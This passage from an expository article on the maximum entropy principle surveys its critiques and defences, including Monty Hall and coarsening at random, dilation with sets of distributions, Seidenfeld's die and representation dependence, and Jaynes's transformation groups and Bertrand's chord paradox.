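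*Maximum entropy method* (2015) offers a partial defence. The average of a sample equals the expected value of a random draw from that sample, so someone who treats the sample average as an expected value is in effect asking about such a draw, and MaxEnt gives the correct distribution for it. The defence works for a closed batch, such as a box of parts with a published average weight, but not for the gambler's next throw, which is not drawn from the sample.

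### Monty Hall and the source of a report

Conditioning on the wrong event can mislead as badly as imposing the wrong constraint. The standard example is the Monty Hall problem. A car is equally likely to be behind any of three doors, and goats are behind the other two. A contestant picks door 1. The host, who knows where the car is, opens door 3 to reveal a goat and offers her door 2 instead. If she conditions on "the car is not behind door 3", doors 1 and 2 each get a probability of 1/2, and she has no reason to switch.

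But she has also seen the host choose door 3. To condition on his choice, she needs a larger list of possibilities, which pairs each position of the car with each door he might open. Let q be the probability that he opens door 3 when the car is behind door 1 and he could open either door 2 or door 3.

| Position of the car | Host opens door 2 | Host opens door 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Door 1 | (1 − q)/3 | q/3 |
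| Door 2 | 0 | 1/3 |
| Door 3 | 1/3 | 0 |

Conditioning on the last column gives door 1 a probability of q/(1 + q). If the host has no preference between doors, q is 1/2, door 1 keeps its original probability of 1/3, and switching wins two times in three. If he opens door 3 whenever he can, q is 1 and the two closed doors are equally probable. If he avoids door 3 whenever he can, q is 0 and the car must be behind door 2. If he doesn't know where the car is and opens door 3 by chance, door 1 also has a probability of 1/2. The contestant sees an open door and a goat in every case, so the right probability depends on the host's protocol, meaning how he chooses which door to open.

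### When the simple space is enough

Nobody wants to model the source of every report, so it is useful to know when one can safely leave it out. Suppose a reasoner receives the report that event U is true. In the enlarged space, each possibility w inside U gets a new probability proportional to

P(w) × P(report of U given w).

Conditioning on U in the simple space leaves out the second factor. This makes no difference if the factor is the same for every w in U, because it then cancels. Statisticians call this condition coarsening at random. It means that the report is equally likely under every possibility consistent with it.

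Monty Hall violates coarsening at random. He reports "not behind door 3" with probability q if the car is behind door 1 and with certainty if it is behind door 2, so the condition holds for this report only if q = 1. But then he never opens door 2 when the car is behind door 1, and the condition fails for the other report, "not behind door 2". Grünwald and Halpern show more generally that when a reasoner might receive either of two reports, the condition can hold for both only if it is certain or impossible that both are true. The condition always holds when the possible reports exclude one another, as when a witness will name the one face that a die shows. It also holds when an experimenter picks a sensor without regard to the state of the world and passes on its reading.

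The condition matters in medicine. Suppose researchers measure the effect of a drug on blood pressure, and some patients drop out before the final measurement. If the effect on the dropouts has the same distribution as the effect on everyone else, the researchers can estimate it from the patients who stayed, but if patients left because the drug was harming them, the estimate will be too favourable. Richard Gill, Mark van der Laan and James Robins proved that no one can refute coarsening at random from the reports alone when the list of possible reports is finite, so the researchers have to find out why people left.

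### Why relative entropy fails the test

Grünwald and Halpern apply the same test to minimum relative entropy updating, asking whether it gives the same answer as conditioning in the enlarged space. Their theorem concerns two events that can happen together or alone, and possibly neither happens. The reasoner will receive one of two reports, each stating a probability for each event. The reports are accurate, meaning that in the cases where a report arrives, the events have the probabilities it states.

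For example, suppose a reasoner thinks that rain in Oslo and a late train in Rome are independent and gives each a probability of .5. She will learn from a bulletin either that both have a probability of .7 or that both have a probability of .3. The two bulletins must be equally probable, since otherwise her probability of rain before the bulletin wouldn't be .5. The table shows the probabilities she gets by minimizing relative entropy after each bulletin.

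| | Rain and late train | Rain only | Late train only | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the bulletin | .25 | .25 | .25 | .25 |
| After "both .7" | .49 | .21 | .21 | .09 |
| After "both .3" | .09 | .21 | .21 | .49 |
| Average of the two updates | .29 | .21 | .21 | .29 |

If she were conditioning on the bulletins, her probabilities after them would have to average out to her probabilities before, but they don't. So minimizing relative entropy could be right after at most one of the two bulletins.

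The theorem makes an exception for reports that Grünwald and Halpern call Jeffrey-like, in which updating on one of the two numbers already brings the other event to its stated probability. A bulletin of .7 for rain and .5 for a late train would qualify, because the reasoner already gives a late train a probability of .5 and thinks the weather is irrelevant to it. Unless both reports are Jeffrey-like, minimizing relative entropy gives a different result from conditioning for at least one of them. A pair of numbers picked at random would almost certainly not form a Jeffrey-like report. Grünwald and Halpern acknowledge that the two methods nearly agree when the constraint is an average over many trials.

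### No rule picks the enlarged space

The theorem depends on which reports the reasoner might have received. Suppose the bulletin service has a third message, "exactly one of the two will happen", which it sends about 14 percent of the time, and it sends the other two equally often the rest of the time. After the third message, minimizing relative entropy gives .5 to rain only and .5 to a late train only. The three updates now average to .25 in every column, so minimizing relative entropy agrees with conditioning.

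Dominiak, Kovach and Tserenjigmid (2025), in *Inertial Updating with General Information*, prove that this freedom is almost unlimited. They consider any finite collection of possible reports that includes a plain report of every event. An updating rule agrees with conditionalization in some enlarged space as long as, after a plain report of an event, it lowers the probability of every possibility outside the event and does not lower the probability of any possibility inside it. This condition even allows rules that leave some probability on possibilities the report has excluded.

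A rule therefore gains little support from matching conditioning in some space. The space has to describe how the reports arise, and often nobody knows that. Dominiak and colleagues describe an AI clinical assistant that reports that 80 percent of similar patients responded to a treatment. To condition on this report, a doctor would need a probability for every report the assistant might have produced, given every outcome for her patient. They think it more realistic for her to take the report at face value and change her beliefs as little as possible. People who build enlarged spaces also build different ones. Skyrms uses long sequences of trials, while Grove and Halpern use the messages that headquarters might have sent in the Judy Benjamin problem.

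Size is another obstacle. Grünwald and Halpern describe a computer system that tracks which of 100 people have a disease. The simple space already has 2¹⁰⁰ possibilities, even without the possible reports. They conclude that the simple space tends to give misleading answers and that the enlarged one is often impractical. They suggest that in many cases, ignoring the extra information would work better than updating on it in the simple space.

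The conditionalizer's position is strongest when someone knows the protocol, as in a designed experiment or a game with rules. Otherwise, she has to invent probabilities for the reports, and it is hard to see why that is better than inventing a constraint.

### Keeping every distribution that fits

A reasoner can also avoid adding assumptions to what she knows. If she knows only that a die has an expected score of 4.5, she can keep every distribution with that mean. She then has a range of probabilities for a six rather than a single one, from 0 if the die shows only fours and fives to .7 if it shows only ones and sixes. Her probability for an even score ranges from 0 to 1. But she still knows the exact expected payout of a game that pays two euros per spot, which is nine euros under every distribution in her set.

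This approach is attractive partly because the width of the set can show how much evidence the reasoner has. In a model that the statistician Peter Walley proposed in 1996, the probability of heads after h heads in n tosses lies between h/(n + s) and (h + s)/(n + s), where s controls how quickly the set narrows. With s = 2, seven heads in 10 tosses give a range from .58 to .75, and 7,000 heads in 10,000 tosses give a range from .6999 to .7001. A conditionalizer who gives heads a probability of .7 in both cases also has this information, since new tosses will move her much less in the second case, but the probability alone doesn't show it. Someone still has to choose s, and a reasoner who allowed every value of s would keep a range from 0 to 1 however often she tossed the coin.

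A set of distributions needs a decision rule, because the best action often differs from one distribution to another. The most common rule is to choose the action whose lowest expected value over the set is highest. Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler gave this worst-case rule an axiomatic basis in 1989. Suppose a ticket pays one euro if the die shows a six. A gambler who uses MaxEnt will pay up to 34.7 cents for it. A gambler who uses the worst-case rule will pay nothing, because what she knows doesn't rule out a die that never shows a six. She also won't sell the ticket for less than 70 cents.

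The two gamblers agree that if they have to announce a distribution and will incur the logarithmic loss, the worst-case rule selects the MaxEnt distribution. They disagree about whether that distribution is good for anything else.

### Safe and unsafe uses of a MaxEnt distribution

Grünwald takes this agreement as a guide to using MaxEnt in *Maximum Entropy and the Glasses You are Looking Through* (2000). He treats the MaxEnt distribution as the best strategy in a particular game rather than as an estimate of the true distribution. The MaxEnt distribution may be wrong and still be useful for some predictions, so he sorts its uses from completely safe to completely untrustworthy.

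Using the MaxEnt distribution to answer a question is completely safe if every distribution that satisfies the constraint gives the same answer. This is true when the quantity to predict equals a constant plus a multiple of the constrained quantity, as in the game that pays two euros per spot. It is also true of the logarithmic loss of a forecaster who announces the MaxEnt distribution, so she can rely on her estimate of that loss.

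The probability of a six is less secure, because the figure of .347 depends on giving the six faces equal weight before applying the constraint. A die's symmetry is a good reason to do that. Without such a reason, Grünwald suggests giving equal weight to the possible values of the constrained quantity. MaxEnt then gives the same answer however the outcomes are described, provided the prediction depends only on that quantity. For other predictions, he considers any specific answer basically arbitrary and advises against using MaxEnt.

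Considering the worst case can also change which distribution a forecaster should announce. Suppose a coin's probability of heads is known to be either .1 or .95. MaxEnt selects .1 because it has the higher entropy. If the truth is .95, a forecaster who announced .1 loses about 3.2 bits per toss on average. The safest announcement is .5, which loses exactly one bit per toss whichever value is true. The usual argument that MaxEnt is safest fails here because the constraint allows two values and nothing between them.

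Grünwald later developed these ideas into a theory of safe probability, a compromise between using a single distribution and using a set. A reasoner may work with one convenient distribution as long as she uses it only for predictions that remain reliable whichever distribution in a larger set is true. In the Monty Hall problem, for example, a contestant who doesn't know the host's habits can assume that q is 1/2. This assumption is safe for deciding whether to switch, because door 2 is at least as probable as door 1 for every value of q, but it isn't safe for pricing a bet on door 1 after the host opens door 3, because the true probability could be anything from 0 to 1/2.

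### When evidence widens the set

Before the host opens a door, every distribution in the contestant's set gives door 1 a probability of exactly 1/3. After he opens door 3, her probability for door 1 ranges from 0 to 1/2, and the range would have been the same if he had opened door 2. She therefore knows in advance that she will be less certain about door 1 once she sees which door he opens. Teddy Seidenfeld and Larry Wasserman analysed this effect, called dilation, in 1993.

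Two coins show it more starkly. Coin A is fair. Coin B has an unknown probability b of landing heads, anywhere from 0 to 1. Someone tosses both, independently, and reports only whether they landed the same way. They match with probability

½ × b + ½ × (1 − b) = ½,

whatever b is. The probability that coin A landed heads and the coins match is b/2. Given a match, the probability that coin A landed heads is therefore b, and given a mismatch it is 1 − b. Before the report, the reasoner gives heads on coin A a probability of exactly 1/2. After either report, her range runs from 0 to 1.

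Dilation can make a worst-case reasoner pay to avoid free information. Suppose she can buy a ticket for 40 cents that pays one euro if coin A landed heads. Before the report, every distribution in her set gives her an expected profit of 10 cents, so she wants the ticket. After either report, the worst distribution in her set gives her a certain loss of 40 cents, so she refuses it. Since she can foresee this, she should be willing to pay up to 10 cents not to hear the report.

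Defenders of sets can say that the wide range is accurate. Once the reasoner knows that the coins match, the result for coin A is the same as the result for coin B, about which she knows nothing. MaxEnt avoids dilation by giving coin B a probability of .5, but it then treats a coin of unknown bias exactly like one that has passed 10,000 tests for fairness. This reasonably defends the range as a description of what she knows, but it doesn't explain why she should pay to avoid the report, which is a problem for the worst-case rule.

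Infra-Bayesianism, which Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel introduced in 2020, applies sets of distributions and worst-case decisions to AI agents. It addresses the problem that the world is too complex for any of an agent's hypotheses to describe completely. It therefore allows partial hypotheses. For example, a hypothesis might predict every second symbol in a sequence and leave the others open. Such a hypothesis corresponds to the set of all distributions that fit its predictions. The agent chooses the policy with the best worst-case expected utility.

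A policy covers every report the agent might receive, and this changes the result in the two-coin example. Buying the ticket whatever the report says has an expected profit of 10 cents for every value of b. Buying it only after a mismatch could have an expected loss of 20 cents, if coin B always lands heads. So the agent plans to buy in both cases. Its updating rule keeps a record of what the policy would have earned under the reports that did not arrive, so the agent still prefers to buy after hearing that the coins match. It has no reason to pay to avoid the report. The drawback is that its decisions depend on what it would have done in situations it now knows did not occur. The designer also still has to choose the hypotheses, and an agent with very wide sets of distributions will guard against worlds it has no reason to expect.

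## Does the answer depend on how the possibilities are divided?

MaxEnt spreads probability over a list of possibilities that someone has to draw up first. Two people with the same information can draw up different lists, and MaxEnt may then give them different answers. Teddy Seidenfeld showed this with an ordinary die in his 1986 paper *Entropy and Uncertainty*.

### Six faces or fourteen cases

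Suppose an observer knows only that one of a die's six faces will land on top. MaxEnt gives each face a probability of 1/6. Now suppose she can see the top and one or two side faces. She describes each throw by the top face and by whether the visible side faces add up to less than, the same as, or more than the number on top. Some combinations never occur. With a one on top, every side face shows at least a two, so the visible sides always add up to more. With a four on top, the visible sides can add up to 3 or 6 but never 4, because the three is underneath.

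That leaves 14 cases. MaxEnt gives each case probability 1/14, so the probability of a face is its number of cases divided by 14. The table shows the results before and after the observer learns that the expected score is 55/14.

| Top face | Possible side sums | Cases | Six faces, no constraint | 14 cases, no constraint | Six faces, mean 55/14 | 14 cases, mean 55/14 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
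| 1 | more | 1 | .167 | .071 | .111 | .071 |
| 2 | less, more | 2 | .167 | .143 | .129 | .143 |
| 3 | less, same, more | 3 | .167 | .214 | .150 | .214 |
| 4 | less, more | 2 | .167 | .143 | .174 | .143 |
| 5 | less, same, more | 3 | .167 | .214 | .202 | .214 |
| 6 | less, same, more | 3 | .167 | .214 | .234 | .214 |

Without a constraint, a one is less than half as probable on the longer list as on the shorter one, although the observer has learned nothing new about the die. The longer list also implies an expected score of 55/14, or about 3.93, whereas the shorter list implies 3.5. The two lists can disagree even when the observer knows the expected score. Seidenfeld fixed it at 55/14 for both. The 14 equal cases already satisfy this constraint, so their probabilities don't change, but on the six-face list MaxEnt makes each face about 1.16 times as probable as the next lower face. The lists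 disagree for every mean strictly between 1 and 6. If the mean is 4.5, for example, the probability of a six is .347 on the shorter list and .331 on the longer one.

The reason is that entropy also counts uncertainty about the side faces. The constraint concerns only the top face, so MaxEnt divides each face's probability equally among its cases. If face x has n(x) cases, the entropy of the longer list is

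H(cases) = H(faces) + Σ p(x) log n(x).

The second term favours faces with many cases. At the maximum, p(x) is proportional to n(x) exp(λx), whereas the shorter list gives exp(λx) alone.

Some refinements leave the answer unchanged. If the observer adds the toss of an unrelated coin to her description, each face has two cases, the second term is constant, and every face keeps its probability. The coin comes out independent of the die. Seidenfeld's general result is that the answer survives refinement only when the added factor comes out independent of the quantity of interest. The formula allows a few coincidental exceptions. If each face had twice as many cases as the one below it, fixing the mean would cancel the difference, because repeated doubling is itself exponential. In the die example, however, the side sums depend on the top face in a less regular way, so the answer changes.

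### A fixed prior removes the problem

The formula also shows that the longer list acts like a prior over the faces. Maximizing entropy over its 14 cases gives the same face probabilities as starting with a prior of 1/14, 2/14, 3/14, 2/14, 3/14 and 3/14 and minimizing entropy relative to it. The two lists therefore represent different priors about the die.

Seidenfeld proved a lemma showing that the trouble comes from that starting opinion. Once a reasoner has a prior, minimum relative entropy updating gives the same answer however finely she divides the possibilities. Suppose she gives each face a probability of 1/6, splits it among the face's cases however she likes, and then learns that the mean is 55/14. The constraint concerns only the faces, so the update keeps the proportions within each face and changes the faces' probabilities as it would if she had listed only the six faces. The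 probability of a three falls from .167 to .150. If its three cases were equally probable, each falls from .056 to .050.

The computer scientists Joseph Halpern and Daphne Koller prove a general version of this result in *Representation Dependence in Probabilistic Inference* (2004). They conclude that MaxEnt depends on the representation because the uniform prior does. A Bayesian who starts from a uniform prior and then only conditions on events has most of the same difficulties. The objection applies to anyone who derives a first prior from a list of possibilities, so it gives no reason to prefer conditionalization to relative entropy as a way of learning.

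### Paris's reply: the descriptions contain different knowledge

Jeff Paris and Alena Vencovská had proved that MaxEnt is the only process that obeys their common-sense principles. In *What You See Is What You Get* (2014), Paris argues that critics have misread the example, because the two descriptions do not contain the same knowledge. Someone who knew only that exactly one of 14 things would happen would have no reason to favour any of them, so 1/14 would be the sensible answer. That answer looks absurd for the die only because critics also know that the cases come from a symmetrical cube, a fact they left out of the constraints.

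Paris supports this with a reversed example. Suppose someone will throw a solid with 14 faces, marked 1 to 14, and the reasoner knows nothing else about it. She should give the first face probability 1/14. If she instead sorts the faces into six groups, with the first face alone in its group, MaxEnt gives that face 1/6. The constraints are the same as in Seidenfeld's example, but here the longer list gives the reasonable answer. So a defender of MaxEnt can't solve the problem by always choosing the shorter list or always choosing the longer one.

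Paris also considers a reasoner who insists that the side sums are relevant. To be fair, she should then include the comparisons from every other numbering of the six faces. This larger description treats all the faces alike, and MaxEnt again gives each 1/6.

Paris's reply shows that failing to use information nobody put in isn't a flaw in MaxEnt. But Paris accepts that the user must still decide which information is relevant. He asks what grounds he has, apart from his "gut feeling", for thinking that facts about his dog are irrelevant to the throw of the die. He expects most people to agree about the die, but he thinks anyone who sincerely believes that the 14 cases sum up the relevant knowledge should answer 1/14 and not blame MaxEnt. He also calls the difficulty of writing down everything one knows a serious objection to using MaxEnt in everyday life.

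People do agree about the die, because they know its faces are physically alike, but that knowledge justifies 1/6 without any appeal to entropy. The reply is less helpful when no symmetry connects the possibilities. In *Measure Selection* (1998), Jaeger considers a reasoner who knows only that the probability of life on Mars is at most .9. If she uses the single proposition "there is life on Mars", MaxEnt gives .5. If she instead uses one proposition for plant life and another for animal life, three of the four combinations include life, and MaxEnt gives .75.

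Renumbering the possibilities doesn't help here, because nothing makes "no life" interchangeable with "plants but no animals". As Jaeger reports, Paris and Vencovská argued in 1997 that the choice between one proposition and two is itself relevant information. That might be true when an astronomer chooses categories based on long experience with planets, but it is hard to believe when someone is filling in a form that happens to have two boxes.

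### What a method without this problem would have to give up

Halpern and Koller asked whether any method could avoid the problem. In one of their two examples, a reasoner has no information about whether an object is colourful. MaxEnt gives "colourful" a probability of 1/2 if that is the only proposition. If she instead defines it as "red or blue or green" and allows an object to have several colours, the probability is 7/8, because seven of the eight possible combinations include at least one colour.

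In the other example, she learns that half of all birds fly. With the propositions "bird" and "flies", MaxEnt gives an object a 1/2 probability of being a bird. With "bird" and "flying bird", the probability rises to 2/3, because every flying bird is a bird and so only three combinations are possible.

Halpern and Koller define an inference procedure as any rule that takes the set of distributions satisfying the reasoner's information and selects a non-empty subset of it. The reasoner may conclude whatever is true of every distribution in that subset. MaxEnt selects the distributions with the highest entropy. Logical entailment selects the whole set, so it allows only the conclusions that the information guarantees. Most useful methods lie between the two.

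Halpern and Koller first consider a requirement they call robustness. Suppose the reasoner adds a statement that connects her old vocabulary with a new one, such as "an object is colourful if and only if it is red, blue or green". The statement has no logical consequences for the old vocabulary alone, so it seemingly should not change her conclusions there. They prove that, under mild assumptions, every robust procedure is "essentially entailment". If the information guarantees only that a probability lies between .2 and .6, with both endpoints possible, the most a robust procedure can conclude is that the probability lies strictly between them.

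In an earlier version of the paper, Halpern and Koller claimed a similar result for representation-independent procedures that met only a weaker condition about irrelevant information. Jaeger found a counterexample in 1996, and Halpern and Koller now say the proof seems to need the full robustness condition.

Their definition of representation independence is less demanding. A translation matches each event in one description with an event in another and preserves "not" and "or". They call it faithful if one event implies another exactly when the translation of the first implies the translation of the second. This prevents the translation from adding information, as it would if it matched two events that might differ with the same event. A procedure is representation independent if it gives corresponding answers under every faithful translation.

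Even this weaker requirement rules out most conclusions. When we know only that some events have probability 1, a representation-independent procedure can again conclude essentially only what that information entails. If an event is neither guaranteed nor excluded, the procedure can rule out at most the probabilities 0 and 1, and every value in between remains possible.

The colour example shows why. Suppose red, blue and green exclude one another, and the procedure gives "colourful" a probability α, strictly between 0 and 1, when the reasoner has no information. Translating "colourful" as "red" requires red to have probability α, and the same argument applies to blue and green. Translating it as "red or blue or green" requires that whole statement to have probability α too. But its probability is the sum of the three, 3α, which can't equal α because α is greater than 0.

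When the information includes numbers, some representation-independent procedures do draw conclusions that it doesn't entail, although the example Halpern and Koller give is of little practical use. Their procedure replaces "the probability is at least 1/4" with "the probability is at least 1/3" and otherwise leaves the information unchanged.

They also prove that representation independence conflicts with even a weak assumption of independence by default. Suppose a reasoner knows only that a coin has a 1/2 probability of landing heads, and she assumes it is independent of the weather in Oslo. Rain then has the same probability, r, whether the coin lands heads or tails. But she could describe days as "odd" or "not odd" instead of rainy or dry, where a day is odd if the coin lands heads and it doesn't rain, or if the coin lands tails and it rains. The coin and the oddness of the day together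 determine whether it rains, so the new description covers the same four possibilities, and her information still concerns only the coin.

A representation-independent method would therefore have to treat the coin and oddness as independent too. The probability of an odd day is 1 − r if the coin lands heads and r if it lands tails. Independence requires these to be equal, so r must be 1/2. If the reasoner then divides the weather into rain, snow and neither, the same argument gives each of the three a probability of 1/2, but these add up to 3/2, which is impossible.

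This is a serious drawback, because default independence was the best reason to prefer Shannon's entropy to Rényi's. Anyone who wants to set aside unrelated matters has to accept that the answer depends somewhat on how the possibilities are described. The 2026 reformulation theorem is compatible with this result because it concerns updating an existing prior.

Halpern and Koller consider the objection that faithful translation is too permissive a standard. Suppose a translation replaces "x is ill" with "x is ill, and so are a hundred named people". The statement "someone is ill" becomes "someone is ill, and so are the hundred". Logically the translation adds nothing, since all the names could refer to one person, but it would be reasonable to become more confident that some further person is ill. They accept that some faithful translations are unreasonable, but reply that their proofs need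 only natural ones, such as translating "colourful" as "red".

Halpern and Koller are reluctant to conclude that every description should have its own answer. Suppose two agents have different sensors and use vocabularies based on them, but neither has observed anything yet. Both can describe the distance to a tree. If the vocabulary determines the prior, they may start with different opinions about that distance, and an agent that swapped its sensors would have to change its opinion before observing anything, which Halpern and Koller find unreasonable.

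### Choosing which redescriptions should make no difference

Their compromise is to require the same answer only under translations that the user considers reasonable. For example, a user may want the same answer when she divides "colourful" into red, blue and green, but have no reason to want it when "red" is translated as "sparrow".

The reasoner starts with a set of priors for each description and updates each prior by minimizing relative entropy. Halpern and Koller prove that her answers stay the same under a faithful translation exactly when every prior in each starting set has a counterpart in the other that gives the translated events the same probabilities. She needs to check this only once, before she receives any information, because the updates preserve this correspondence.

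The choice of starting set determines how much she can conclude:

- With only the uniform prior, she gets MaxEnt, whose answers survive any refinement that splits every possibility into the same number of cases.
- With every prior that gives each possibility some probability, her answers survive all faithful translations, but she can conclude little more than logic entails.
- With every prior that treats separate subjects as independent, she keeps default independence, and her answers survive any faithful translation within a subject.

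In the last case, the coin and the weather would be separate subjects. She can divide rain into drizzle and downpours without affecting her other conclusions, but she doesn't have to accept a description in terms of "odd" days, because it mixes the coin with the weather. If she learns the separate probabilities of rain in Oslo and a late train in Rome, she multiplies them to get the probability of both, as MaxEnt does. If she has no information about rain, she keeps the whole range of probabilities from 0 to 1, while MaxEnt would give rain a single probability that depends on her list of possibilities.

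This seems the most sensible general response to Seidenfeld's example, because it requires the reasoner to state which differences between descriptions she considers unimportant. It doesn't tell her how to decide, and she could decide wrongly. For instance, someone who puts the top face and the side faces of a die into separate subjects would be wrong about how dice work.

Jaeger instead uses the information to choose the partition. He proves that for any constraint, there is a unique coarsest partition that can express it. His method applies MaxEnt to that partition and leaves open how the probability is divided within each cell. If the constraint is that life on Mars has a probability of at most .9, the partition has two cells, "life" and "no life". The method gives life a probability of .5 whether or not the reasoner also has words for plants and animals. It gives plant life a range of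 probabilities from 0 to .5.

When Seidenfeld's die has a known mean, Jaeger's method gives the six-face answer. The constraint distinguishes faces with different scores but not cases with the same score, so the coarsest partition consists of the six faces, and the probability of a one is .111 in both descriptions. Without the mean, there is no constraint, so the coarsest partition has only one cell and the method allows any probability from 0 to 1 for a one. It gives the ordinary judgement that a die has six equally probable faces only if someone adds that judgement as a constraint.

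Jaeger shows that his version of MaxEnt keeps some of the original's useful properties. Information on an unrelated subject still makes no difference, and a weaker form of default independence remains, in which the lowest and highest probabilities of separate events multiply. But his version can't always select a single distribution, because Paris had proved that the results of any rule that does so can change when a proposition is replaced with a compound one.

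The method is also discontinuous. If the reasoner learns that the probability of life on Mars is at most .999999, the method gives .5. If she learns only that it is at most 1, the method gives the range from 0 to 1. Jaeger defends this jump by arguing that even a very weak constraint introduces a concept the reasoner must take into account. It would still be strange for a person's opinion about life on Mars to depend on whether someone had ruled out probabilities above .999999.

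### When the language itself changes

A reasoner who has chosen one description may later acquire new words, and conditionalization doesn't determine what they should then believe. It revises the probabilities of propositions the reasoner could already express, and learning a new word isn't learning that one of those propositions is true. In *Bayesianism and Language Change* (2003), Williamson regarded this as a serious challenge to Bayesians, who normally define probabilities over a fixed language, and outlined a practical method for changing degrees of belief when a finite language changes.

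Some additions to a language don't change the probabilities MaxEnt assigns to the original propositions. Suppose a reasoner knows that a coin's probability of heads is between .6 and .9. MaxEnt selects .6, the value closest to .5. If she adds the proposition "the coin is a quarter", about which she has no information, every possibility splits into two and the probability of heads stays at .6.

Jaeger compares this with the centre-of-mass method, which averages all the distributions that satisfy the constraints. That method initially gives heads a probability of .75, which many people find more natural. But just adding the word "quarter" lowers it to about .729, because the method then averages over distributions with four outcomes instead of two.

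Other additions to the language reverse the comparison. *Invariant Equivocation* (2016) considers adding sentences about higher-order evidence, which bears on how plausible the various physical probabilities are. When the reasoner has no such evidence, adding these sentences can change the answer from Williamson's method but does not change the centre-of-mass answer.

A simplified case shows how the extra sentences can affect MaxEnt. Suppose the coin's physical probability of heads is known to be either .6 or .9. Williamson's method allows any degree of belief in heads between these values and selects .6. Now let the language include the sentence "the physical probability is .9", and require the reasoner's degree of belief in heads to match whichever physical probability she supposes. Uncertainty about which value is correct now adds to the entropy, so MaxEnt gives the new sentence a probability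 of about .41, and the degree of belief in heads rises to about .72.

When new words do affect the answer, a reasoner could recompute all her probabilities in the new language, or she could keep her old ones and use MaxEnt only for the new distinctions. Suppose she gives life on Mars a probability of .5 and then learns the words "plant" and "animal". If she recomputes, "only plants", "only animals", "both" and "neither" get 1/4 each, so the probability of life rises to .75. If she keeps her old opinion, the probability of life stays at .5, and the first three possibilities get 1/6 each.

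Recomputing fits Williamson's general theory, in which beliefs depend only on present evidence and language. If languages contain evidence about the world, as he argues, a new word can carry evidence too. This is plausible when scientists introduce a term because they have discovered a new kind of thing, but much less so when someone learns an existing word from a dictionary, since she learns how other people classify things and nothing about Mars.

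Keeping the old probabilities avoids that result, but it makes a person's beliefs depend on the order in which she learned her words. Someone who had the words "plant" and "animal" from the start would give life on Mars a probability of .75. She could then disagree about Mars with someone who learned those words later, even though both now have the same evidence and language. Objective Bayesians want people in that position to agree, so keeping the old probabilities means giving up part of the reason for using MaxEnt.

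## Does the answer depend on how a continuous quantity is measured?

Redescribing a problem can change MaxEnt's answer even when nobody splits or merges any possibilities. Suppose a reasoner knows only that a box is a cube with a side of at most one metre. She can describe it by its side X, in metres, or its volume Z = X³, in cubic metres, both of which lie between 0 and 1. If she uses the side, MaxEnt makes X uniform, so the side is shorter than half a metre with probability 1/2. If she uses the volume, MaxEnt makes Z uniform. A side shorter than half a metre means a volume below 1/8, so the probability is now 1/8.

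### Why the entropy of a density changes

A continuous quantity has a density p(x), which gives the probability per unit of x. The obvious counterpart of entropy replaces the sum with an integral:

h(X) = −∫ p(x) log p(x) dx.

But a density depends on the scale. When the side grows by a small amount dx, the volume grows by 3x² dx. The same probability then covers an interval 3x² times as long, so the density of Z is p(x)/(3x²). Putting this into the integral gives

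h(Z) = h(X) + ∫ p(x) log(3x²) dx.

The extra term is larger for distributions that favour big boxes, because the volume scale stretches the long sides and compresses the short sides. This term plays the same role as the unequal numbers of cases per face in Seidenfeld's die. The table gives both entropies, computed with natural logarithms. The entropy of a density can be negative, unlike the entropy of a list.

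| Distribution | Probability that X < 1/2 | Entropy on the side scale | Entropy on the volume scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Side uniform | .500 | 0 | −0.901 |
| Volume uniform | .125 | −0.432 | 0 |

### Jaynes's background measure

Jaynes replied that this integral is the wrong formula, because nobody had derived it. Shannon's theorem covers only lists of outcomes. If one starts with a list of points and lets them crowd together, the entropy leads instead to

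H(p) = −∫ p(x) log( p(x)/m(x) ) dx,

where the background measure m(x) describes how densely the points lie around x. A change of variable divides p and m by the same factor, so their ratio stays the same and so does the answer. Maximizing this quantity amounts to minimizing relative entropy to m.

The reasoner now gets the same probability from the side and the volume, but she has to choose m. Without a constraint, her distribution is proportional to m, so MaxEnt adds nothing to her choice. A constraint can make the choice matter less. If she learns that the expected side is 0.75 metres, a measure uniform in the side gives X < 1/2 a probability of .142, and a measure uniform in the volume gives .125. Jaynes acknowledged that m is the prior for "complete ignorance" and that it had to come from outside the principle.

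### Symmetry as a source

Jaynes looked for that source in symmetry. He asked which changes would turn a problem into one that looks the same to someone with no further information, and required the prior to keep the same form under those changes. For example, two observers estimate how often an event occurs, using clocks that run at different speeds. If one observer's rates are q times the other's, and both are equally ignorant, the density f must satisfy f(r) = q f(qr) for every q. Only a density proportional to 1/r satisfies this. It gives rates between 1 and 10 the same weight as rates between 10 and 100.

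The same rule would settle the dispute about the box, because a density proportional to 1/x for the side implies one proportional to 1/z for the volume. However, its total weight near zero is infinite, so the reasoner also needs a lower limit. The probability that the side is shorter than half a metre is .849 if the lower limit is a centimetre and .900 if it is a millimetre. Statisticians call a prior with infinite total weight improper. Jaynes regarded such priors as background measures for use with real constraints, not as anyone's opinion.

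The method also requires deciding which changes leave the problem the same. For measurements with an unknown mean μ and an unknown spread σ, Jaynes shifted μ and rescaled the errors around it, and obtained a prior proportional to 1/σ. Changing from inches to centimetres multiplies μ as well as σ, and the same argument then gives a prior proportional to 1/σ².

The standard test case is a problem that Joseph Bertrand published in 1889. Someone draws a chord of a circle at random. What is the probability that it is longer than the side of an equilateral triangle inscribed in the circle? The answer is 1/2 if the distance from the chord's midpoint to the centre is uniform, 1/3 if the two endpoints are uniform on the circumference, and 1/4 if the midpoint is uniform over the area of the disc.

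In *The Well-Posed Problem*, Jaynes (1973) argued that only 1/2 is correct. Bertrand did not specify the circle's orientation, size or position, so a definite solution can't depend on them. If it doesn't depend on orientation or size, the density of the chord's midpoint at distance r from the centre must be proportional to r^(q − 2) for some positive q, and the probability of a long chord is (1/2)^q. This excludes the method that gives 1/3, because choosing endpoints uniformly does not produce a density of that form. To account for position, Jaynes imagined a straw lying across two overlapping circles. The distribution of chords is the same for both circles only if q = 1, which gives a probability of 1/2. He and a colleague tossed broom straws onto a five-inch circle, and the chord lengths from 128 successful tosses fitted the prediction closely.

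Drory (2015), in *Failure and Uses of Jaynes' Principle of Transformation Groups*, derives the other two answers from the same three symmetries. Suppose someone throws a dart and draws the chord centered on it. If the circle moves slightly, the dart stays where it is and the chord changes, whereas with a straw the line stays and the midpoint changes. Translation invariance now requires q = 2, which gives 1/4. Choosing a point on the circumference with a spinner, and then a direction from that point with a second spin, gives 1/3. Drory concludes that Jaynes's symmetries describe a way of selecting chords, and that the experiment confirmed a model of how carelessly thrown straws land. This seems right, since Bertrand's question doesn't mention straws. According to *The Principles of Probability* (2025), indifference requires only that the distribution be the same in every direction, which is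 compatible with any answer from 0 to 1.

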